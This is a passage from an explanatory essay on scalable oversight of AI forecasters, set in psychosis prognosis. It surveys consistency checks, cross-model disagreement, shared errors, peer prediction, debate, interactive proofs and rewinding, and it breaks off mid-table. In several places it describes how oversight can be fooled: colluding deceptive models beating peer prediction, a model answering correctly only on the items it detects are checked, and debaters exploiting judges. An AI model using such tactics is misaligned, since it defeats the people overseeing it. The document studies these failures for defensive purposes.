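Fluri and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about distant events, such as whether women will hold more than half the seats in the US Senate in 2035. The table shows how often each model strongly violated a rule, meaning its violation score was above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

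| Rule | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| A running total never falls, and a record time never rises | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

In the first row, a strong violation means that the two probabilities added up to more than 20 points above or below 100%. In the last row, a gap of only 4 points counts as a strong violation, so the table exaggerates how much harder Bayes' rule was for GPT-4. Random variation between runs explained less than a fifth of the strong violations in the rewording test.

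Newer models still give inconsistent probabilities. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), Yuan, Alur and colleagues tested a forecaster built on GPT-5.1 that could search the news. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite should have added up to 100%, but the total was typically off by about 22 percentage points (root mean square). *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) lists similar failures by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, including different probabilities for two wordings of a question about mail-in ballots.

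How much a model contradicts itself depends on how researchers ask the questions and how they extract the probabilities. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models did very well on two checks that compared the possible outcomes of a single event. Yuan's forecaster answered each question separately, which makes contradictions more likely. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tested Qwen3.8-27B on statements and their negations, whose probabilities should add up to 100%. The totals were off by an average of 29 points when researchers read the probabilities from the model's first output token, and by 12 points when the model wrote out a number.

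### Checks for a prognosis

A clinic could put together a similar set of checks for a model that predicts psychosis:

| Rule | Example of a violation |
|---|---|
| Risk within 12 months cannot exceed risk within 24 | 30% within 12 months, 24% within 24 |
| The chances of psychosis and of no psychosis add up to 100% | 30% and 80% |
| Risk of psychosis cannot exceed risk of "psychosis or psychiatric admission" | 30% and 25% |
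| A group's risk is the average of its subgroups' risks, weighted by size | 25% for the whole group, but 30% for the two fifths who use cannabis and 10% for the rest |
| Rewording the notes doesn't change the risk | 20% and 35% |

In the fourth row, the group's risk should be 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 10% = 18%.

The treatment must be the same in all the questions. If the 12-month figure is for usual care and the 24-month figure is for a course of therapy, the second can be lower without contradicting the first. Some plausible rules, such as that worse symptoms mean a higher risk, also have exceptions, because a patient with worse symptoms might get treatment sooner. Answers that break such a rule deserve a closer look, but they aren't necessarily wrong.

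The rewording check is the most useful one for language models; a conventional risk formula doesn't use the wording. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) tested whether the style of a medical case changed models' triage advice, using only cases in which most clinicians gave the same verdict on both versions. GPT-4o's accuracy on one task fell from 96.0% to 86.6% when the text took an uncertain tone. A model this sensitive to tone could give two patients with the same symptoms different risk estimates because one of them, or her doctor, writes more hesitantly.

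The first violation in the table shows how much a contradiction can prove. The true 12-month risk can't be higher than the true 24-month risk, so the model's two errors must add up to at least 6 points, and one of them must be at least 3 points. We can also find a pair of forecasts that is sure to score better. Suppose the clinic replaces both figures with their average, 27%. Here is the total squared error of each pair:

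| What happens to the patient | 30% and 24% | 27% and 27% |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis in the first year | 1.068 | 1.066 |
| Psychosis in the second year | 0.668 | 0.606 |
| No psychosis within 24 months | 0.148 | 0.146 |

The second pair does better in every row, so the clinic knows today that the original pair was not the best available. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) uses the same reasoning to measure how bad a violation is. It treats the forecasts as prices and calculates the profit a gambler could guarantee by betting against them. This measure penalises errors near 0% and 100% more heavily. Giving an event and its opposite 89% and 1% counts more than five times as much as giving them 50% and 60%, though both pairs add up to a total 10 points away from 100%.

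Averaging can improve the pair of estimates overall while making one of them less accurate. If the true risks were 18% and 24%, the original 24-month figure was exactly right and averaging made it wrong. Yuan and colleagues make this point with an election forecast. A contradiction alone doesn't show which figure to change, so a clinic that finds one should check the patient's record and the model's reasoning before using either figure.

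### Consistency without accuracy

A program could pass every check in the clinic's table and still be useless. Suppose it gives every patient a 14% risk of psychosis within 12 months, a 19% risk within 24 months, and a 25% risk of psychosis or admission within 24 months. These figures never contradict each other, and rewording the notes doesn't change them. In a clinic with those rates, the program would also be well calibrated. But its AUC is 0.5, because it doesn't distinguish between patients. Requiring the risks to vary wouldn't help much, since a program could base them on the day of the month each patient was born.

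More consistent forecasters tend to be more accurate. Paleka and colleagues compared how much language models violated ten consistency checks with their Brier scores, where lower is better, on questions that had since resolved. The correlation between total violations and Brier score was between 0.49 and 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure. Violations of a check on conditional probabilities had the strongest correlation, at up to 0.92. The check on events and their opposites was much less reliable, and on one set of questions the forecasters that violated it more were somewhat more accurate. The researchers tested only a small selection of forecasters, and they attribute part of the correlation to better models being better at both tasks.

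The correlation is less useful once a developer optimises for consistency. Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to remove particular contradictions. This made the forecasts more consistent on the targeted checks, but didn't reliably improve their accuracy or their consistency on other checks. In Yuan's experiments, one method removed every violation but made the Brier score 4% worse.

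Yuan and colleagues did better with a small language model trained to read the reasoning behind each forecast and reconcile the contradictions. It reduced violations by 82% to 90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the Brier score improved by only 2.7%. But they trained the model partly on questions with known outcomes, which a clinic still waiting for its first outcomes does not have. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a finding that training forecasters on real outcomes also makes them more consistent, even when consistency is not a goal of the training. Improving accuracy therefore seems to improve consistency more reliably than the reverse.

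An overseer should use these checks to reject a model or to question a particular estimate. They are easy enough to run on every patient, and an overseer should not trust a model that often fails them. Passing them is only weak evidence in a model's favour, especially if the developer knew which checks the overseer would use.

### Disagreement between models

A second model can catch errors that don't involve a contradiction. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, published in March, have one model answer a question and a second model read the answer. For each token (a word or part of a word), the second model produces the probability that it would have assigned to that token at that point. Their main measure, cross-model perplexity, combines these probabilities:

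perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log pₜ)

Here T is the number of tokens in the answer and pₜ is the second model's probability for token t. If an answer has two tokens, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, the perplexity is 1/√(0.5 × 0.02) = 10. If both probabilities are 0.9, it is about 1.1. A high perplexity suggests that the first model is wrong. The method takes little compute because the second model doesn't have to generate any text. A variant, cross-model entropy, measures how uncertain the second model is at each token position, regardless of which token the first model chose.

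Gorbett and Jana tested whether these measures could pick out wrong answers, using the AUC, which here is the chance that a wrong answer got a higher disagreement score than a right one. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, cross-model perplexity averaged 0.73, compared with 0.60 for the first model's own uncertainty. On GSM8K, which consists of school maths problems, the figures were 0.62 and 0.58. On TriviaQA, when the models had a relevant passage to read, cross-model entropy scored 0.74 and the first model's own uncertainty 0.73. Without the passage, the first model's own uncertainty did best.

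On MMLU, a second model of the same size from a different developer worked as well as a much more accurate one, probably because models with different training make different confident mistakes. But a stronger second model helped on TriviaQA, presumably because two models that lack the same fact can't correct each other. The AUC there averaged 0.78 when the second model was much more accurate than the first and 0.59 when the gap was small. One pair with almost equal accuracy scored 0.42, which is worse than guessing.

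All the models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to leading systems. An overseer with enough resources can often do better with a simpler method, by having the second model answer the question itself and comparing the two answers. On GSM8K, this raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.90.

Gorbett and Jana could calculate an AUC because these benchmarks all have known answers. A clinic could compute the same disagreement score for a prognosis, but it wouldn't know whether high scores marked the wrong predictions until the outcomes were known. The benchmark questions are also about settled facts, which one model may have learned and another not, whereas no model has learned whether a particular nineteen-year-old will become psychotic.

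Two models can disagree about a risk without either being at fault. Suppose one model uses a patient's symptoms and estimates her risk at 60%, while another uses her brain scan and estimates it at 20%. Both can be well calibrated, because the first estimate describes patients with similar symptoms and the second describes patients with similar scans. The disagreement is still useful because it shows that her prognosis depends heavily on which evidence the clinic considers.

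### Errors that models share

Agreement is reassuring only if the models tend to make different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models make the same one. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

share of cases both get wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

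Suppose two models that predict psychosis each miss 30% of the patients who will become psychotic. If their errors are independent, both miss 9% of these patients. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, both miss 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.21 = 17%, nearly twice as many. The models agree that these patients are safe, so comparing their predictions gives the clinic no reason to look again.

A correlation of 0.4 is realistic for current language models. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured average correlations of 0.46 and 0.38 between 15 models on two sets of questions. Chen then gave 330 competition maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, more than twice the share predicted by the correlations between pairs of models. Some of these failures may reflect mistakes in the answer key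 or the grading, which would make every model look wrong. Chen had already found and replaced one faulty grading program.

Different models often choose the same wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models failed a multiple-choice question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote did not always select it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors, so this problem may not go away as models improve.

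Asking the same model repeatedly is no safer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs in which models answered each graduate-level science question 50 times. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

Overseers might try to avoid shared errors by using models from different developers. Gorbett and colleagues tested this on 15 open-weight models, using simple classifiers to determine from each model's internal activity whether it treated a claim as true. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models treated as true fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Choosing more accurate models would usually help more than choosing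 more varied ones.

Consistency checks can expose some of these shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues give two models pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If both models accept both claims, they have both accepted the false one. The share of pairs of claims where this happens is therefore a minimum for how often the models are wrong together. On three datasets, between 8% and 37% of what two models jointly accepted was false, but the minimum found by this method was only 2% to 11%.

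A consistency check between two models misses cases where both accept the false claim and reject the true one. If both accept "She will stay well for two years" and reject "She will become psychotic within two years", the check gives the same result whether they are right or wrong. Latent class models fail for a similar reason when raters share mistakes.

### Peer prediction

Peer prediction scores a respondent by how well its answers help predict others' answers. It comes from research on how to reward people for honest answers when nobody can check them. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, ICLR 2026) applies it to language models.

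In a talk about the work, Qiu and colleagues introduce the simplest version of the mechanism with a puzzle. A circle of radius 1 rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. How many times does it turn? Most people say 3, but the answer is 4. Suppose Alice says 4 and predicts that Bob will say 3, while Bob says 3 and predicts that Alice will say the same. Only Alice predicted the other's answer correctly, so the mechanism ranks her as the greater expert without anyone having to check the geometry. The idea is that someone with more information can work out what a less informed person will think, but not the other way round.

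This version assumes that both respondents are honest, start from the same background beliefs and reason correctly from what they know. A dishonest Alice could easily cheat by predicting Bob's answer as well as she can and answering the puzzle itself at random. Bob can't predict a random answer, so she would often look like the expert. Even an honest Alice might look like the expert only because she knows a lot about how people like Bob think. A model that had read every psychiatry textbook could predict a psychiatrist's prognosis very well without knowing better than he does what will happen to the patient.

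The version that Qiu and colleagues tested asks respondents only for their answers. A third model, which they call the expert even though it can be much weaker than the respondents, estimates how likely one respondent's answer is, first without and then with another respondent's answer to read. The respondent whose answer it reads gets

score = log(probability with the answer) − log(probability without it)

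If reading Alice's answer raises the probability of Bob's answer from 20% to 40%, Alice scores log 2, or about 0.69. If it lowers the probability to 10%, she scores −0.69. Qiu and colleagues prove that, when everyone shares the same background beliefs, nobody can expect to gain by lying if everyone else is honest. If beliefs differ, this still holds approximately when the pool of respondents and experts is large and varied enough.

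The peer prediction experiments had mixed results. Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, then retrained it using peer prediction scores from an expert about a sixtieth of its size. The retraining restored most of the lost accuracy. The correlation between the scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but close to zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. For individual answers, the highest correlation with correctness was 0.19, and with the largest expert it fell to −0.16. Correlations with a right-or-wrong outcome tend to be low, but that doesn't explain why this one was negative.

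Collusion is a more basic problem, and the proofs don't cover it. In one experiment with four respondents, the scores favoured the honest ones when one was deceptive, but favoured the deceptive ones when two or three were. A smaller expert did better, though not reliably when three of the four were deceptive. The same failure can happen without collusion. If models learned the same mistake from the same training data, each one's wrong answer helps to predict the others', and they all score well.

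Peer prediction also gives little credit for knowledge that only one respondent has. In their talk, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that respondents have no incentive to reveal information they know nobody else has. Suppose a model discovers a real sign of coming psychosis in brain scans, and no other model uses it. Its answers would be more accurate than the other models' answers but would predict them poorly where the two differed, so a model that repeated the textbook prognosis would get a higher score.

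## Debate, questioning and interactive proofs

Consistency checks and peer prediction use only a model's answers. An overseer can also ask for the reasons behind an answer and check those. But a model that knows more than the overseer can give a flawed reason that sounds convincing. Some scalable oversight methods therefore have a second model look for errors, while others ask questions that are likely to expose a false claim.

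### How debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed using debate to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two models see a question and each state an answer. They take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. One model wins only if the other loses, so training rewards each for exposing the other's errors.

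The judge can settle a debate without following the whole argument. Suppose one model claims that 46 pages of an 800-page hospital record mention hallucinations, and its opponent disputes the number. The first model must split its claim into 20 pages in the first half of the record and 26 in the second, for example. If the total is wrong, at least one of these counts is wrong, so the opponent picks a half with a wrong count and the first model splits it again. After about ten splits they disagree about a single page, which the judge can read. If the total was right, the first model can keep giving correct counts until the judge reads the disputed page and finds in its favour. Irving and colleagues describe the same procedure for counting prime numbers.

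They also give a general version. Let H(q, x, y) be 1 if the judge sides with the first model after seeing the question q, its statement x and the opponent's reply y. The first model can win this short debate if

there is an x such that H(q, x, y) = 1 for every y

To win the shortest debate, the first model needs a statement that no reply can defeat. Longer debates add more statements and replies. Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect play, a judge who can do only quick checks can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with limited memory but perhaps only after an enormous number of steps. A judge who hears from only one model can settle only questions whose answers have a proof the judge can check quickly.

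In practice, debate relies on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show where this holds, and *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) asks whether it holds for statements that are not easy to fact-check. The original proof also allowed the honest model an unrealistic amount of computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents versions in which the honest model needs far less, even if the dishonest one has much more. In ordinary debates, though, a dishonest model may still be able to make an argument so convoluted that its opponent cannot find the flaw, which Beth Barnes described in 2020 as the obfuscated arguments problem.

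Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each image, and it named the right digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. In the debates, an honest player and a liar each named a digit and then took turns revealing pixels. The honest player won 88.9% of the time, or 74.4% when the liar did not have to name a digit in advance. Neither player could lie about a pixel, so the judge always had some evidence that was certainly true.

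### Experiments with human and AI judges

Researchers measure what the second model adds by comparing debate with consultancy, in which one model argues alone and the judge can question it. They usually assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees with it is right only half the time, however much the model knows. In open consultancy, the model argues for whichever answer it prefers, so a judge who always agrees with it is as accurate as the model. Open consultancy is closer to what happens in a clinic and is harder for debate to outperform.

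Early experiments with people gave conflicting results. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two rounds did not help judges answer questions about a short story. In 2023, Michael and colleagues used questions from the same collection and found that debate helped. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) lists Michael and colleagues' explanations for the difference: their debates continued until the judge was ready to decide, the judge could ask questions, and the judge never saw the story, whereas Parrish's judges could read it for a limited time.

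The hidden story gives the debaters something to quote. Khan and colleagues (2024) also hid a text from the judges and found that debate helped. But when Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested AI judges without a hidden text, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Kenton's result is more relevant to prognosis, because the patient's outcome hasn't happened yet and debaters can't quote from it.

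In experiments with 507 people, Carro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of 100 questions about little-known science and technology, such as whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words. The share of judges who chose the right answer from two options rose from 41.3% before reading a debate to 57.6% afterwards (p = 0.028). With consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

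Debate therefore corrected some false beliefs, but it did not make the judges reliable. Working back from the percentages gives 92 judges for these debates and a 95% interval of about 47% to 67% for their final accuracy, so they may have done no better than guessing. They also started with lower accuracy than the consultancy judges, so they had more room to improve. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Higher confidence also went with higher accuracy. In a larger pool of people who had read debates, those at least 85% confident were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the pool.

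The results for AI judges depended on the model. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance, and the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more favourable to debate, and its version of consultancy does not force a model to defend a false answer. It also cites a 2025 comparison of four oversight games. Debate did best for a given gap in ability between overseer and model, but all four games succeeded less often as the model grew stronger.

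Training models to win debates has had mixed effects. According to Carro and colleagues, Wells and colleagues (2026) found that it improved mathematical reasoning but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues (2026) found that it made models less likely to game their reward than a standard method of training on AI feedback did.

### Judges who already believe the model

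A judge in a real clinic will often know which answer the model prefers and that the model is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) argue in *Confirmation bias* that this knowledge weakens scalable oversight, because people look for evidence that supports what they already believe. They tested two simple ways to help judges, neither of which was a full debate.

In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They could question an AI model whose first answers were right on three of the four. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by always accepting the model's first answer. Half of them also read the model's arguments for both options. Reading the arguments did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, and it made their stated probabilities slightly worse. It did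 help on questions where the model was wrong, but Recchia and colleagues had not planned that analysis.

The second study gave people more time and better pay. Each of 106 freelancers answered 48 questions. For each one, they saw an AI model's answer, which was again right 75% of the time, and spent about 20 minutes checking it online. Half of them also got a list of AI-written questions to research. The two groups were right 73% and 74% of the time, so they did no better than if they had accepted all of the model's answers. After the research, people were more confident in the model's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Ten others who did the research without any AI help averaged 73%, and two of them scored higher than all 106 freelancers.

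Confirmation bias could explain the rise in confidence, but so could misleading sources. A model may get a question wrong because the easily available sources are misleading, and those sources would mislead a human researcher too. One could test this by comparing people who had seen the model's answer with people who had not, using only the questions it got wrong. A group of ten is too small for a convincing comparison.

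Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier, more encouraging experiment, in which people working with a model did better than both the model alone and people alone. They concluded that the people had probably contributed facts the model lacked, an advantage that shrinks as models learn more.

Debate may partly counteract the bias, since Carro's human judges moved away from false beliefs. AI judges were less consistent. When Carro and colleagues instructed models to hold a false belief about a topic, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 4% to 20% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13% to 8%. An easy precaution is to hide the model's preferred answer until the judge has decided.

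### Checks by a fallible person

In an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions a powerful but untrusted prover, choosing questions that will probably expose a false claim. Computer scientists normally assume that the verifier never makes a mistake. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) drops this assumption so that the verifier can be a person.

Suppose a model has summarised a long patient record in 20 statements. A psychiatrist wants to accept the summary if every statement matches the record and reject it if at least half do not. He picks a statement at random, asks the model for the supporting passage, and compares it with the original record. Two numbers describe this check:

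- q is the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that he carries out correctly. Here it is 50%, because at least half of a bad summary's statements are wrong.
- c is the lowest chance that he carries out the check correctly. Suppose it is 80%.

In the worst case, a bad summary passes every check that he gets wrong. The chance that it passes one check is then at most

1 − c × (1 − q) = 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6

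If the checks are independent, a bad summary passes five of them at most 0.6⁵ = 8% of the time. Zhang and colleagues turn this into a rule for when to stop. The psychiatrist starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 1/0.6 each time the summary passes a check, and rejects the summary at the first failure. He accepts it only when the score reaches 1/0.05 = 20, which takes six passed checks and keeps the chance of accepting a bad summary below 5%.

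More checks also give a good summary more chances to fail, because the psychiatrist may misread a correct passage. Even if the model always supplies the right passage, a perfect summary is guaranteed only a 0.8⁵ = 33% chance of surviving five checks. If he got 98% of checks right, a perfect summary would survive at least 90% of the time and a bad one at most 3.5%. The method therefore needs checks that are easy enough for people to get right almost every time.

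The 8% figure also depends on independence, which is doubtful when one person does all the checking. Suppose that in 20% of bad summaries the errors all involve an abbreviation that he misunderstands, so every check passes. In the other 80%, each check passes half the time. The average chance of passing one check is still 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%, but the chance of surviving five is

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5⁵ = 22.5%

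This is nearly three times the earlier figure. A bad summary that has passed four checks has a 90% chance of passing the fifth, because it is probably one of those he misunderstands.

Zhang and colleagues' theorems replace the independence assumption with a condition that is just as hard to meet. The 60% limit must hold at every stage, whatever the model has said and however the earlier checks went. Zhang and colleagues warn that an average success rate is not evidence for such a limit. Nobody has yet tested whether people can carry out the checks reliably enough.

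In simulations, a second AI model questioned the first, but without the random checks or the scoring rule. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's right first answers and 15% of its wrong ones unchanged. Questioning did not help on the harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which were too difficult for Haiku. It accepted 25% of the right answers and 32% of the wrong ones.

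### Rewinding the model

A verifier who controls the computer running a model can restore the model to an earlier state, which is impossible with a human witness. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, use this to check long computations without debate's assumption that one of two models is truthful.

Suppose a model must judge whether each of 100,000 clinical notes describes a hallucination, and then combine the judgements into one result by a fixed procedure. The overseer can check only a few notes. If the model could detect which notes she was checking, it could answer correctly for those and falsely for the rest. To prevent this, she has the model decide all its answers and then saves a snapshot of its state. She asks about one note, restores the snapshot, and asks about another. The restored state contains no trace of the earlier question,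 so the model's answers cannot depend on what else she asked.

A few checks are enough if the result is robust, meaning that it would stay the same if a small share of the judgements changed. If it can tolerate errors in 10% of them, a false result requires more than 10% to be wrong, and 18 random checks would all miss the errors at most 0.9¹⁸ = 15% of the time. Other parts of the protocol check that the model combined its answers correctly. Guan and colleagues prove that an honest model always passes and that a dishonest one gets a false result accepted at most a third of the time, however much computing power it has. Five runs reduce this limit to (1/3)⁵, or 0.4%. Multiplying is valid because the overseer restores the model before each run and a program carries out the checks.

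In a test based on the handwritten digits from the original debate experiment, the verifier needed about 80 checks for a computation with 67 million judgements. The model that produced the proof took about 60 times as long as the computation alone would have taken. The computation was a majority vote, and Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the verifier could have estimated the result without a proof by sampling about 80 judgements. The protocol is needed for more complicated procedures.

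The method requires that the model have no notes or other memory that survive a rewind, which rules out a model that can write to an outside database. Guan and colleagues also do not count the resources needed to save and restore a model. A clinic that uses a model on a company's servers cannot rewind it unless the company provides a way. A result is also not robust if a patient's score is just above a treatment threshold, because one changed judgement could move it below. Finally, the proof assumes that the overseer's judgements are correct, and it shows only that the model followed the procedure, not that the procedure predicts psychosis.

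### A debate about one patient

Suppose Model A gives a 19-year-old at clinical high risk a 35% chance of psychosis within two years, and Model B gives her 15%. They debate in front of her psychiatrist, who can settle several kinds of dispute without waiting to see whether she develops psychosis.

One kind is about the contents of her record. If Model A claims that she hears voices every week, Model B can quote the note, which records two episodes while she was falling asleep. The psychiatrist can read the note and, if it is ambiguous, ask her.

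The models may also start from different base rates. Model A might use the 22% transition rate among the earlier Melbourne patients, and Model B the 11% among the later ones. They could then argue over how the researchers recruited each group and how long the follow-up lasted. The psychiatrist can check those facts, but he still has to judge which group his patient resembles more.

Debate can also expose a citation that does not support a claim. If Model A relied on Bonnett and colleagues' risk formula with its apparently misprinted sign, Model B would only need to point out that the formula gives a typical patient a risk about eight times the rate in the study. A busy psychiatrist might not notice the wrong sign, but could follow this objection in a minute. Models can also cooperate to make claims easier to check, as in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026),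 where they work together to reduce a disagreement to a simpler point that a weak judge can check.

No debate can settle whether she will become psychotic. Irving and colleagues note that it is useless to debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody ever reveals the coin. Her case is harder still, because the outcome has not happened yet. If Model A predicts that she will become psychotic, Model B has no fact to refute it, and more rounds would not supply one. The versions of debate by Brown-Cohen and colleagues can deal with chance, but they require the honest model to be able to simulate the process in dispute, and nobody can simulate the next two years of her life.

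A defender of debate could reply that the psychiatrist only needs to know whether 35% is a well-founded probability, not what will happen to the patient, and that the evidence for this exists now. This is partly right. A debate could show that Model A misread the notes, counted the same symptom twice or relied on a study of much sicker patients. Irving and colleagues also want judges to reward a model that admits ignorance and can justify it, so Model B could win by showing that the evidence supports nothing more precise than "between 10% and 30%".

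A probability can be inaccurate even if no objection raised in a debate defeats it. Debate follows one line of argument at a time, while a prognosis combines many weak clues. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak clue only if the other side overstates it. They add that people find such arguments hard to judge and that this needs testing. Even a perfect judge would need to know how much weight each clue deserves and whether clues overlap. Researchers can learn that only from patients whose outcomes are known.

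Both models may also be right if they use different evidence. Suppose 100 patients have written records like hers, and 15 of them will become psychotic. Model A has also analysed recordings of their speech and correctly divides them into 20 patients with a 35% risk and 80 with a 10% risk. Model B's 15% is still right for the whole group, but Model A's figures are more useful because they show which patients need closer attention.

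Model A might still lose every debate. Its accuracy may come from a pattern in thousands of tiny features of speech, and it cannot put that pattern into words. Model B can cite a published base rate, while Model A's only argument would be that she sounds like people who became psychotic. A sensible psychiatrist would side with Model B, and the clinic would lose the better forecast. Model A could instead invent a plausible reason, such as her long pauses. As Zhang and colleagues point out, a model's explanation need not describe how it reached its answer, so if Model A won with that reason, the psychiatrist would learn little about whether 35% was right.

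Irving and colleagues accept some loss of accuracy, because a model that cannot explain its answers may be more accurate but less trustworthy. This policy is reasonable when a model proposes an irreversible action. It is less attractive for a prognosis, where the unexplained pattern may be the only reason to use the model.

Model A's one remaining good argument is its record. It could report that 140 of the 400 earlier patients to whom it gave a risk of about 35% became psychotic. Model B could then ask whether the outcomes had leaked into the training data, how many patients dropped out, and whether the 400 resembled this patient. The psychiatrist, perhaps with a statistician's help, can judge the answers without understanding the speech pattern. But the support for 35% would then come from the 400 outcomes, and if nobody has collected them yet, he has no good reason to prefer Model A's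 figure to the base rate.

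## Testing the overseers on questions with withheld answers

Researchers can test whether debate or questioning improves an overseer's judgement by using cases where they know the truth and the overseer doesn't. The overseer uses one of these methods to decide which of a model's answers to accept, and the researchers count the mistakes.

### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra proposed a test of this kind in 2021 and called it sandwiching, because the model's ability at the chosen task lies between that of non-experts and that of experts. The non-experts must get reliable answers from the model, and the experts take no part until they judge the results at the end. For example, people without medical training might try to get sound health advice from a language model without consulting a doctor or a textbook, and doctors would then judge the advice. The non-experts stand in for everyone in a future where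 models are more capable than any human expert.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran the first experiments in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). They simplified the design by using answer keys instead of experts and by letting participants chat with the model but not retrain it. One task used questions from MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test. The other used questions about a story of about 5,000 words, which was too long to read within the five-minute limit.

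| Who answered | MMLU | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with its best prompt | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People using the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, or people without a time limit (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model did better than people or the model did alone, but these averages come from only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues had hired five for each and left out the best one, who had beaten the model without help. That fits the design, which calls for non-experts. More seriously, participants saw the right answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked, which an overseer who must wait three years for an outcome can't do. Participants were also overconfident. When their combined vote on an MMLU question reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right 81% of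 the time.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the MMLU results and found that people who sent the model more than one message were less likely to answer correctly. This may be because harder questions led to longer conversations, but it also fits a strategy of answering when you know and otherwise copying the model. That strategy would stop working once the model knew everything the person did. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues that is consistent with this. People and AI systems working together usually did better than either alone when the people were better at the task, but worse than the system alone when the system was better.

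*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) extends the design to people who want a piece of software but lack the expertise to specify it fully or check the result. They supervise a model as it writes the specification, and an expert evaluator judges how closely the specification matches what they wanted.

### A test with clinicians and a finished cohort

Sandwiching needs a source of answers that is better than the model. If a model predicts psychosis better than psychiatrists do, researchers can use patients' outcomes as that source instead of expert judgment. They could give clinicians the baseline records from a completed cohort study, have them judge a model's predictions using different oversight methods, and reveal the outcomes at the end.

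Two published studies come close to such a test. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) compared 259 clinicians working alone, with all of an AI system's predictions, or with some predictions withheld. (Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily.) The predictions were diagnoses of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. Withholding some of them reduced the harm from wrong predictions overall but led clinicians to miss more disease. The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, which no clinic could do, and they didn't test prognoses. Van Dee's study of first-episode psychosis did, and its psychiatrists revised their predictions after seeing a neural network's. But it presented the network's predictions in only one way, so it couldn't compare oversight methods.

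A fuller test could randomise clinicians to four groups:

| Group | What the clinicians see |
|---|---|
| Record only | The patient's baseline record |
| Prediction | The record and the model's yes/no prediction of psychosis within two years |
| Questioning | The same, with the chance to question the model |
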